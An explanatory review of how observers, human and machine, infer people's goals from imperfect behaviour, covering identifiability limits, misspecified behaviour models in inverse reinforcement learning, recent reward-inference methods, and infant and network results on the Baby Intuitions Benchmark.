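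Suppose that she can also act to make the sword more likely, and that she does so over many trials. To reverse her rationality for only one kind of decision, the observer needs a more complicated planner, which is anti-rational when she speaks but rational when she acts, or the reverse. A planner that is rational in both cases is simpler, so Occam's razor favours it. An assumption about regret can therefore make Occam's razor useful where it wasn't before.

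But people aren't always sincere. The woman might be thanking a beloved but formal aunt for the phone out of politeness. Once the observer adds rules for when to believe her, he again has to separate real goals from complicated exceptions.

### How people manage

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. When people offer prices close to a random number they have just heard, nearly everyone regards this as a bias, called anchoring, rather than as evidence that they value paying such prices. Since the proofs apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The six-month-olds who expected a ball to jump efficiently, although they had seen it make only pointless jumps, may have been relying on such an assumption.

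A second essay, *Normative assumptions*, tries to identify what people treat as irrelevant. It considers three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, participants pay more after hearing a high random number. In the second, they pay more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. The third is the same as the second, but the organisers broadcast everything to the world. The essay classes the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as something in between. The change in price could be the same each time, but people think that feelings and reputation matter and random numbers don't. The second and third versions are thought experiments, and the classification is one person's judgement, though many readers will probably share it.

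*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that evolution gave people an "empathy machine" for modelling others as being like themselves. People use it both to predict what others will do and to judge what others want, so realistic goals seem like the simplest explanation of behaviour. A machine learning system without it might predict behaviour perfectly and still infer that people are always fully rational.

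This explains how people can agree despite the proofs, but agreement doesn't make their assumptions correct. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A machine that copied one group's assumptions would reach that group's conclusions, but it would need some such assumptions to avoid absurd conclusions. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers someone who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. A sensible observer treats the coffee as a limitation or a mistake. But an observer free to choose what counts as a mistake could decide that people want heroin and are mistaken in not trying it, since they would seek more once they had tried it.

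### Speech and the brain

A person's answers about what she wants are also behaviour, and her policy already includes what she would say to any question. Her answers help the observer only if he assumes that she is honest and knows what she wants. He could train a program to detect lies, but he would then be relying on the answers of whoever labelled the examples. The second *Normative assumptions* essay suggests first teaching a machine to recognise the main human emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, then using it to interpret their answers. It acknowledges that this training also depends on human labels, and that people's stories about themselves are inconsistent.

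Looking inside the agent provides a different kind of evidence. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards could give her opponent Bob a better one, but he has been betting confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

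She makes the same decision in both cases but calculates it differently. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the program in her head could tell the two cases apart, as long as he knew which part represented the cards and which represented her chance of winning. With a human brain, he would first have to work out which activity represents what, and whether a signal that looks like wanting really is wanting.

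### Recent attempts to separate goals from mistakes

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that more data may not help. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records of a person's behaviour, but the best action for her differs between them. A procedure that uses only the records gives the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds. Its chances of being right in each add up to at most one, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or good reasons to exclude one of the worlds can avoid this limit.

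*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks for such help. A person shows the robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop, keeping the cup upright but passing the laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The paper's version of the Boltzmann model gives each feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ and reward weight θᵢ, but only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. A product near zero can therefore mean either that she doesn't care or that she wasn't paying attention.

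Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks the person to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests improved the learned rewards significantly compared with random requests or collecting more data. The method is practical because it makes only modest normative assumptions, namely that people don't act against their own goals and that they pay attention to a feature when asked about it. It also uses a language model to estimate which features people are likely to care about, which indirectly brings in shared human assumptions.

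*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who learn from distorted feedback. A user chooses repeatedly between options that succeed at different rates, and an observer sees the choices but not the results. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, a user who overlooks half of all successes experiences rates of 40% and 20%. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates, provided that both start with the same expectations and choose in the same way. The observer can then only guess which user he is watching.

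The observer can do better by intervening if the bias depends on what the user already believes. In confirmation bias, someone who is confident in an option tends to disregard its failures. The observer makes that option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts out confident enough, the observer can make the next choice an arbitrarily reliable test by forcing enough failures. The test can't detect the user who overlooks half of all successes, because she notices every failure just as an unbiased user does. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening remains an open question.

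The test doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would respond to any intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user, both of whom want to succeed. A third user who enjoyed failing would also keep choosing the option, and the observer would mistake her for a biased user who wanted to succeed.

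## What if people do not act as the model assumes?

In the earlier example with two goals, A and B were each six steps from the start, and an agent took two steps towards A. Suppose a walker wants to reach A but wrongly believes the direct route is closed, so she takes a longer route that starts towards B. After two steps, she is four steps from B and eight from A if she turns back and takes the direct route, which is in fact open.

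An observer who assumes that her beliefs are correct does the same calculation as before with the goals swapped. He gives B a probability of 0.88 if β is 0.5 and 0.98 if β is 1. The more efficient he assumes she is, the more confident he becomes in the wrong goal. Watching for longer also makes him more confident in it. After two more steps towards B, he gives B a probability of 0.98 even if β is 0.5.

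He could protect himself by lowering β. With β at 0.1, he would give B a probability of only 0.60 after the first two steps, but he would also learn very little from walkers who know the way. Allowing for the particular mistake works better, but he has to know which mistake that is. Suppose he thinks that one in ten people going to A believe the way is closed. Those people would start towards B, so A's weight is 0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−4β) instead of exp(−4β). With β at 1, B's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.90, and it can't rise above 0.91 however large β is.

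### Which mistakes can pass for noise?

People depart from efficiency in several ways, and a noise parameter such as β copes well with only some of them.

| Departure | Example | What an observer who allows only for noise tends to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | She steps the wrong way, then corrects herself | The right goal, after a few more steps |
| Myopia | She looks three steps ahead and misses a café four steps away | She doesn't care about the café |
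| Present bias | She plans to skip the bakery, then buys a cake as she passes | She wanted the cake all along |
| False belief | She goes round an open gate that she thinks is locked | She is going somewhere else |
| Hidden cost | She has a sore knee and avoids the steps up to the library | She doesn't want to go to the library |
| Action for an audience | She walks towards the wrong door because someone is following her | She wants the wrong door |

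Random slips do little harm if they are independent, because they point in different directions and later steps outweigh them. But if one wrong turn makes the next more likely, several in a row can look like a deliberate route.

The other departures push her behaviour in the same direction every time, so more observation doesn't average them out. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available immediately, also makes people inconsistent. On some days the woman may take a longer street to avoid passing the bakery. The observer sees an inefficient walk home and has to treat it as a slip or look for something she wants in that street.

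Sometimes a hidden cost or preference only makes the observer miss evidence, without leading them to infer a false goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person whose grocery shop is to the northeast and whose workplace is to the southeast. She can reach the shop equally fast by going north or east first, but she always goes north because that way leads through a park. If she sets off east, someone who knows her habit will infer that she is going to work, but an observer who considers only walking time will find the two destinations equally likely.

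An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a diner orders salad because the soup has run out, an observer who thinks soup was available may wrongly conclude that she prefers salad. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error and found that it can sometimes be catastrophic for inferring rewards.

### Actions meant for an observer

People sometimes act to influence what others conclude about their goals. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a baby near some candy and a cupcake. If it moves south, it probably wants the candy, though it might want the cupcake. An actor playing a baby that wants the cupcake could move west instead, which is a worse route to the cupcake but makes the goal much clearer.

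To find such moves for the robot and the cheese, the program starts from 500 random arrangements of the characters in the kitchen. It builds an animation from each one, adding at each step the move that most improves the score. To make a helpful robot look helpful, the score is the probability that a simulated observer assigns to the robot being helpful, summed over all steps.

The same search can find animations that disguise a motive. To create a plot twist, Chandra and colleagues scored the first half of the animation by how helpful the robot seemed and the second half by how hostile it seemed. In the resulting animation, the robot appears to help the cheese by pushing it to the pink tile, but then keeps pushing and traps it against the wall.

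Adjusting β doesn't solve this problem, because a lower β delays every true conclusion as well as the false one. To detect a pretence, the observer needs a behaviour model in which the agent chooses actions for their effect on his conclusions as well as for her own goal. He also needs some idea of how often people pretend, since otherwise he could suspect anyone who helped.

A model that assumes efficient action can infer the wrong goal even from honest communication. Someone who points at a high shelf may want a box put there, but the only outcome her movement efficiently brings about is a raised arm. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests treating behaviour as an indication of a goal rather than an attempt to achieve it.

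### Which errors can a behaviour model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches between a behaviour model and real behaviour are harmless. Let f be the observer's behaviour model, g the rule that the person really follows, and R* her true reward function. The observer sees the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, he settles on a reward function R̂ that satisfies

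f(R̂) = g(R*)

Suppose a system assumes that people act according to a model f, but their behaviour actually follows g. The model f is robust to this mismatch if every reward function R̂ that the system could infer from the behaviour is close enough to the true reward function R*. The definition also requires that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R̂ is close enough to R*. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a robot can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

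| Observer's model | When he gets the best policies right | When he gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the model is exactly right and the person uses every best action | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, in every state | Only if nothing but β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy (a maximum-entropy model for uncertain outcomes) | No simple condition known | Only if nothing but the weight on randomness is wrong |

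The middle row shows why a noise model can allow for some mistakes. If stepping north is best and the walker does it 40% of the time, with 30% for each of two other steps, the Boltzmann model still identifies north as best. The frequencies of the worse steps don't have to reflect how bad they are. The model also works if she only occasionally holds a false belief, because her most frequent first step will still be towards A. If she holds it every time, her most frequent first step is wrong, and the guarantee fails.

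The table also implies that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem concerns the ranking that an observer reaches after seeing the whole policy, and changing β only rescales the rewards. β does matter in the example with two goals, where the observer has seen only two steps and β determines how confident he is when choosing between the goals.

### How far can a small error spread?

The observer may also be wrong about the decision problem rather than the rule for choosing actions. He may assume the wrong discount factor γ, for instance if the person he watches is more short-sighted than he thinks. He may also be wrong about the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that she plans with. For example, if the walker wrongly believes the gate is locked, she plans as if stepping into it would get her nowhere.

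In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models tolerates any error in γ or in the transition probabilities. The theorem about γ applies to models in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, in environments where actions make some difference. The theorem about transitions applies to models in which behaviour depends only on the expected reward of each action, however that reward is divided among the possible next states. In their 2024 paper, they add that any policy computed from the optimal Q values has the same weakness to errors in the transition probabilities, so they expect this result to cover most behaviour models.

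These proofs require exactly the same best policies, so they leave open whether a small error does much damage. In 2022 the two researchers presumed that it would not, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that in the worst case it can. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that however small the error in γ or the transitions, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions holds in every case.

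For example, suppose a walker can go straight home, which is worth 1 to her, or go through a shop, which is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes it is 0.90. He sees her go straight home. One reward function that fits this choice gives 1 for going straight home, 900 for entering the shop and −1,000 for leaving it at the next step.

| Discount factor | Going straight home | Going through the shop |
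|---|---|---|
| 0.90, which the observer assumes | 1 | 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0 |
| 0.89, which she really has | 1 | 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10 |

The inferred reward fits her behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumption, but a robot that combines it with her real discount factor will take her through the shop. The 900 and the −1,000 come from potential shaping, which cancels out only when the discount factor used for planning matches the one used for shaping.

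No sensible observer would settle on that reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. An observer who considers only plausible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is among them. For example, if he knows that only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. The discount factor is hard to get right, though. Researchers who estimate how fast people discount future rewards get a fairly wide range of answers, and those who design learning programs often choose the factor somewhat arbitrarily.

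Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as those from watching only a limited number of walks. If a behaviour model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour, nearly opposite reward functions can produce arbitrarily similar policies. The simplest case is a person with a very weak preference. With β at 1, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.2% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.8% of the time. An observer who misestimates this rate by half a percentage point can get the preference backwards.

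The person loses almost no reward by making that mistake. The theorem still holds if the observer considers only reward functions of a certain total size, because shaping terms can make up nearly all of that size while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too have a worst-case result. Schwarzer and colleagues summarise it as showing that arbitrarily small errors in the behaviour model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward when actions vary continuously, as steering does. But Hong and colleagues also identify assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the behaviour model, so halving the model's error halves the bound on the reward's error. They checked their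 theory with simulated and human data.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. Many of the results also require strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the fit worsens steeply in every direction away from the best reward parameters. Hong and colleagues don't establish whether this usually holds. Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error, which is by the ordinary distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward makes this distance large even though the ranking of policies stays the same. The distance can also be tiny when the ranking is reversed, as happens when very small rewards all change sign.

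The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different conditions and measure different errors. Together they suggest that a better model of people is worth having if something else, such as a good set of features, already excludes strange reward functions. They don't show how large the errors usually are.

### When does it help to know about a bias?

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred rewards far less accurately than one who knew how the person was irrational. This held in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving simulation, whose examples included a short-sighted driver.

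Their results also suggest that a rough model of the bias may be enough. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of irrationality but was wrong about its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even an observer who assumed the wrong kind of myopia did significantly better. This is encouraging because psychologists can often tell which way people err but not by how much.

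Chan and colleagues think that irrationality can also help inference. Suppose an observer knows that a woman counts immediate rewards double. She can have a coffee now or lunch in an hour. An unbiased person would wait for lunch if it were worth more to her than the coffee, but this woman waits only if it is worth more than twice as much. If she waits, the observer learns more about how much she values lunch than he would if an unbiased person waited. If she takes the coffee, he learns less, because lunch could still be worth nearly twice as much to her as the coffee.

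### Learning a person's way of planning

If nobody can write down how people behave, perhaps a machine could learn it. The impossibility result from the previous section rules out learning both the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, so any such method needs another source of information, often a set of tasks in which the reward is already known.

Some researchers have used such tasks with people to fill in one missing part of a behaviour model. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, these projects estimated quantities such as a person's β or her beliefs about the effects of her actions. In one of them, Milliken and Hollinger used the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle to estimate how skilled drivers were.

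In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner. Their first method assumes that the learner has examples of complete policies and the reward functions behind them, and that later demonstrators plan in the same way. It uses a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm. The algorithm calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and repeats this until the values settle. Training can change the details of these steps, so the network can learn to make the same planning mistakes as the demonstrators.

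To infer a new person's reward, the method holds the trained planner fixed. It starts with a guess at the reward and adjusts that guess until the planner's policy matches the person's. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds and found that wrong assumptions about the demonstrator could produce dramatically wrong rewards. Nobody has extended the method beyond problems small enough to list every state.

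### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), a method by Schwarzer and colleagues, trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. For each training task, it needs some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network turns the recordings into a compact description of the task. Another part uses that description to predict the reward of any state. Training reduces the average squared error of these predictions.

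Suppose walkers get a reward of 1 for reaching their goal, and one in ten of the training walkers who start towards B want A. For a new walker who starts towards B, a well-trained network will predict a reward of about 0.9 at B and 0.1 at A. These predictions depend only on how often walkers who start that way want A, so the network doesn't need information about which of them believe a route is closed.

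Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SRI does as well on average as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that rewards vary continuously, that the labelled states can come from anywhere in the environment, and that training finds the best network in a sufficiently flexible family. The most demanding assumption is that new people behave like those in the training data. If the town puts up a sign saying that the route to A is open, the 0.1 will be too high, and it will be impossible to tell this from the walkers' first steps.

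The researchers tested SRI on a simulated robot arm that either reached for a target or picked up an object and placed it. They programmed demonstrators to fail, some by moving at random much of the time, some by reaching steadily for a point away from the goal, and some by circling the wrong point. The score is the share of the initial distance to the goal that the trained robot eliminated, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that it got no closer. In one test, the demonstrators only reached towards the place where the object should go and never touched the object. A robot trained on the rewards that SRI inferred from these gestures scored 0.82 in the pick-and-place task, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored 0 or below.

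Performance depended heavily on how much labelled data SRI had. The table shows its scores when the demonstrators circled the wrong point.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Training on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

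SRI worked much better when behaviour was consistently wrong than when it was random. If every demonstrator reaches for the mirror image of the goal, the network can learn to reverse the error, but randomness removes information about the goal. Most of SRI's failures came from gaps in the labelled states, where the robot sometimes found places with high predicted reward but low real reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a version of SRI on the grid worlds that Shah and colleagues had used, with six kinds of biased demonstrator and a noisy version of each. This version matched or beat Shah and colleagues' learned planner in all twelve cases. They suspect that the earlier method loses accuracy because it has to learn a planner and then work backwards through it.

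None of the demonstrators in these experiments was a person. This matters because Orsini and colleagues found in 2021 that human demonstrations differ detectably from those that the standard behaviour models generate. It is also unclear how researchers would obtain goal labels for people. A researcher can tell volunteers to put a cup on a shelf and record that as their goal, but this assumes that they want to do what they were told and that they will behave the same way when pursuing their own goals.

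### One learned policy for each goal

GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning) addresses the simpler problem of choosing from a list of goals. It needs demonstrations labelled with the agent's goal, but no reward values. For each goal, it trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, including the agent's habits and mistakes. It can then infer the goal from part of a new path without any planning. It compares each observed action with the one each policy would have taken, and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference.

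Elhadad and colleagues turned the example of the park into a test on a small grid with a northern and a southern goal. Several shortest paths led to each goal, but the simulated agents always went north first to reach the northern one and east first to reach the southern one. The researchers compared GRAIL with GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how good each action is for each goal and assumes that agents choose accordingly. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a method assigns every path to the right goal and falls with missed and false assignments. After seeing 20% to 40% of a path, GRAIL scored 1 and GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

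This result shows the value of knowing an agent's habits more than it shows that one method is better. Only GRAIL learned from demonstrations of the habit, so GRAQL could not infer that an agent who started east was avoiding the northern route.

In a second test, the agents made pointless turns before every move. The table compares F1 scores for these inefficient paths with those for efficient ones. It covers two of the imitation methods GRAIL can use, behavioural cloning and Ho and Ermon's discriminator-based method.

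| Paths | Possible goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Inefficient | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Inefficient | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Efficient | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Efficient | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
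| Efficient | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRAIL helped most when the agents were inefficient and there were many possible goals. With two goals and efficient agents, GRAQL did slightly better. Each score is an average over ten problems, and the standard deviation for GRAQL and cloning was often 0.2 or more, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

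Elhadad and colleagues also tested GRAIL on a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, showing it only the first 2% of each movement. When the movements were noisy, its F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than that of DRACO, a recogniser that trains its policies on the true reward for each goal. The paper is inconsistent about which did better when the movements were clean.

The method needs little data or time to train. On the grid, cloning needed seven demonstrations and about five seconds per goal, compared with 300 seconds for GRAQL. But it needs a new policy for every goal, and it can't recognise a goal that isn't on its list. Its scores are also not probabilities, so an observer can't simply combine them with a prior. The researchers wrote the grid demonstrations by hand and generated those for the arm with a trained program, so these experiments don't show how well GRAIL would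 learn a real person's habits.

### Proposing explanations and checking them with a planner

The methods above also need many labelled examples, whereas a person can often see what someone is doing after watching once. To address this, the method in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) keeps a mild version of the efficiency assumption and generates likely goals using a vision-language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and images.

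1. The vision-language model receives a video of the demonstration and a description of the scene. It proposes several explanations, each written as a short program, such as "move the object whose colour doesn't match to the top-right corner".
2. A planner works out different ways of carrying out each explanation in that scene and what each would cost in distance and time.
3. The method scores each explanation by how probable it makes the plan that the person followed. It uses the Boltzmann rule for the choice of plan, but treats all movements that carry out the plan as equally likely, so a wobbly hand doesn't count against an explanation.
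4. The vision-language model sees the scores and proposes better explanations, and the process repeats.

The planner can distinguish a goal from an obstacle. In one demonstration, someone moves a green circle and then puts another object in the top-right corner. Even a plan whose only goal is to place the second object has to move the circle out of the way, so the method doesn't need to include the circle in the task.

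The researchers created 35 simulated tasks, 25 easy and 10 hard, in which an agent slides shapes around a table. People demonstrated the tasks by operating the agent by remote control, so their movements were naturally imperfect, even though they were trying to show the task. After three demonstrations of an easy task, the method carried it out correctly in 59% of new scenes. The same vision-language model without the planner succeeded in 22%.

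A program can carry out a task without capturing what the task is. For example, a program that always uses the top-right corner will succeed at a task that allows any top corner. The researchers therefore also used a language model to judge whether each inferred explanation matched the real one. On the hard tasks, the full method scored more than 3.5 times as high as the vision-language model alone, but still well below what it scored on the easy tasks.

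In an informal survey, 24 people watched the same videos and described the tasks. The method did better after three demonstrations than people did after one. It also matched people when the researchers counted its best five explanations and beat them with its best ten. Those comparisons favour the method because people had only one answer each.

Besides the demonstration, someone has to supply the vocabulary for describing objects and a detailed model of what the agent can do, and the vision-language model has to estimate realistically what people are likely to want. The planner also uses the real position of every object, so if the person had moved the green circle because she wrongly thought it was in the way, the method would search for a task that required moving it.

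## Do trained models attribute goals without attributing beliefs?

A program that plans with the real position of every object attributes goals but not beliefs. It is harder to tell whether a trained neural network does the same, since nobody wrote goals or beliefs into it. Researchers have to infer this from its predictions.

When the agent and the observer have the same facts, the agent's goal and the layout are enough to predict its path. Testing whether the observer attributes beliefs to the agent therefore requires a case in which the agent doesn't know something the observer knows.

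*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test for ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2018. An agent in a grid world prefers blue objects but has to visit another square before going to one. In the meantime, the experimenters swap the blue object with another object. If the agent hasn't seen the swap, an observer who considers only the real layout will expect the agent to go to the blue object's new position, while one who considers what the agent has seen will expect it to go to the old position.

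A belief can also explain an action without being false. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks and can't see both spots at once. Suppose she walks past an open truck, finds the other spot empty, and comes back. The walk would have been wasted effort if she had known the spot was empty, but it makes sense if she preferred a different truck and thought it might be there.

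Researchers have turned the infant experiments into two benchmarks for machines, but neither tests whether a network attributes false beliefs. Passing them therefore shows at most that a network attributes goals.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that both infants and machines can take. The observer watches simple shapes move around a grid world, seen from above. Each episode shows eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then a test video that is either expected or unexpected. The unexpected video usually looks more like the first eight than the expected one does, so an observer who only compares movements will find the expected video more surprising.

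| Task | First eight videos | Test | What should be surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | The agent keeps choosing one of two objects, which stay in roughly the same places | The objects have changed places | It goes to the old place and gets the other object |
| Several agents | The agent keeps choosing one object, wherever it is | The same agent or a new one chooses the other object | The original agent changes its choice |
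| Inaccessible goal | The agent keeps choosing one object, wherever it is | It chooses the other object | It does so although nothing blocks its usual choice |
| Efficient agent | The agent goes around a wall to an object | The wall has moved or disappeared | It takes the old path, which is now needlessly long |
| Inefficient agent | The agent takes the same curved path with no wall in the way | It takes a needlessly long path | Nothing, according to the benchmark |
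| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key to remove a barrier around an object | The barrier is gone or no longer in the way | It fetches the key anyway |

The benchmark treats the inefficient agent as unpredictable because the infants who saw the circle jump over nothing did not seem to expect anything in particular afterwards. A network passes this part if it rates the same detour as more surprising from a previously efficient agent than from an inefficient one.

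Networks can train on 28,000 simpler episodes before the test. In these, an agent goes around walls to a single object, chooses between two objects right beside it, or uses a key to free itself from an enclosure. In some, a new agent takes over partway through. None of the episodes shows anything unexpected. The training episodes therefore contain every element of the test, but a network has to combine them in new ways, for example by predicting a choice between two objects that are far away.

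Infants show surprise by looking longer, while a network's surprise is measured by its prediction errors. As the test video plays, the network repeatedly predicts the next step, and the error is how far each prediction is from what happens. The largest error counts as the network's surprise. If the errors in a short video were 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, its surprise would be 0.9. The network gets a pair of videos right if its surprise is greater for the unexpected one, so guessing would score 50%. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because averaging the errors gave the networks lower scores.

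Researchers score video models of physics in a similar way. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a model that has captured the relevant principles should find plausible videos less surprising than implausible ones. A model that passes this test hasn't necessarily captured the principles, because it can find the right video surprising for an irrelevant reason, such as the agent heading for the more distant object.

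### Efficient paths to the wrong object

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks based on ToMnet. Each compresses the first eight videos into a list of numbers describing the agent and uses that list to make predictions about the test video. The averaging network ignores the order of the frames in those eight videos and predicts the agent's next movement. The sequence network also predicts the next movement, but it processes the frames in order. The video network processes them in order too, but it predicts the whole next frame.

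*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) later applied inverse planning to the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Task | Averaging network | Sequence network | Video network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Several agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
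| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficient agent, old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Efficient agent, detour of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| Efficient or inefficient agent takes a detour | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Key, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Key, barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| Key, barrier sometimes in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

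The networks had learned to predict short paths but not which object the agent wanted. The averaging network scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. The other two networks mostly predicted that it would go to the nearer object. In the key tasks, they also tended to predict that the agent would go straight to the object, which is correct when there is no barrier but wrong when the agent needs the key.

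The networks therefore reproduced only part of the teleological stance. They handled the constraints fairly well, at least for a single object, but they did not infer a goal from the agent's earlier choices.

The Bayesian model scored at least 94.9% on every task. It infers which object each agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves, measured by β in the Boltzmann rule, and carries both estimates from one video to the next. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be careful, taking the shortest path 90% of the time, or careless, taking it half the time. After seeing eight shortest paths, the observer is almost certain that the agent is careful and gives a detour next time a probability of about 10%. That probability would be about 50% after eight detours, because the observer would be almost certain that the agent is careless.

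This model rates a test video as surprising if the video changes the model's estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency, or contains movements that the model can't explain well. The model doesn't represent what the agent believes, and it assumes that the agent knows which objects are out of reach. A machine can therefore get nearly everything in the benchmark right without attributing any beliefs.

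The comparison with the networks isn't equal, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the exact position of everything and the rules of the grid world, while the networks had to work from pictures. A variant of their model that first converts 3D scenes into positions performed similarly on another version of the benchmark.

### How infants did on the same tasks

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the videos to 11-month-olds over video calls. In their main experiment, they collected 288 responses from 58 infants, 32 of whom completed all six tasks.

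The infants passed only two tasks. They looked longer when the agent went to a different object in the old place (p = 0.049) and when a previously efficient agent took a needlessly long path (p = 0.008). They had also passed both in a smaller experiment. Their looking times did not differ reliably on the other four tasks. Some of these failures may be due to the videos. For example, the new agent appeared only in an expected video, so infants may have looked at it because it was new. They may also not have understood what the key did.

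Stojnić and colleagues compared the infants with the same three kinds of network. The networks again failed to connect the agent with its preferred object. They predicted even more strongly than the infants did that an efficient agent would stay efficient, but made no particular prediction about an agent that had been inefficient. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, while the networks predict it only for agents already shown acting efficiently.

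This evidence for the claim about infants is weak. After watching the inefficient agent, the infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient path (p = 0.119). The researchers rely on finding no significant difference between this task and the one with the efficient agent, but that doesn't show that the infants responded the same way to both. There is better evidence of a default expectation in the finding that six-month-olds who had seen only pointless jumps still expected a low one.

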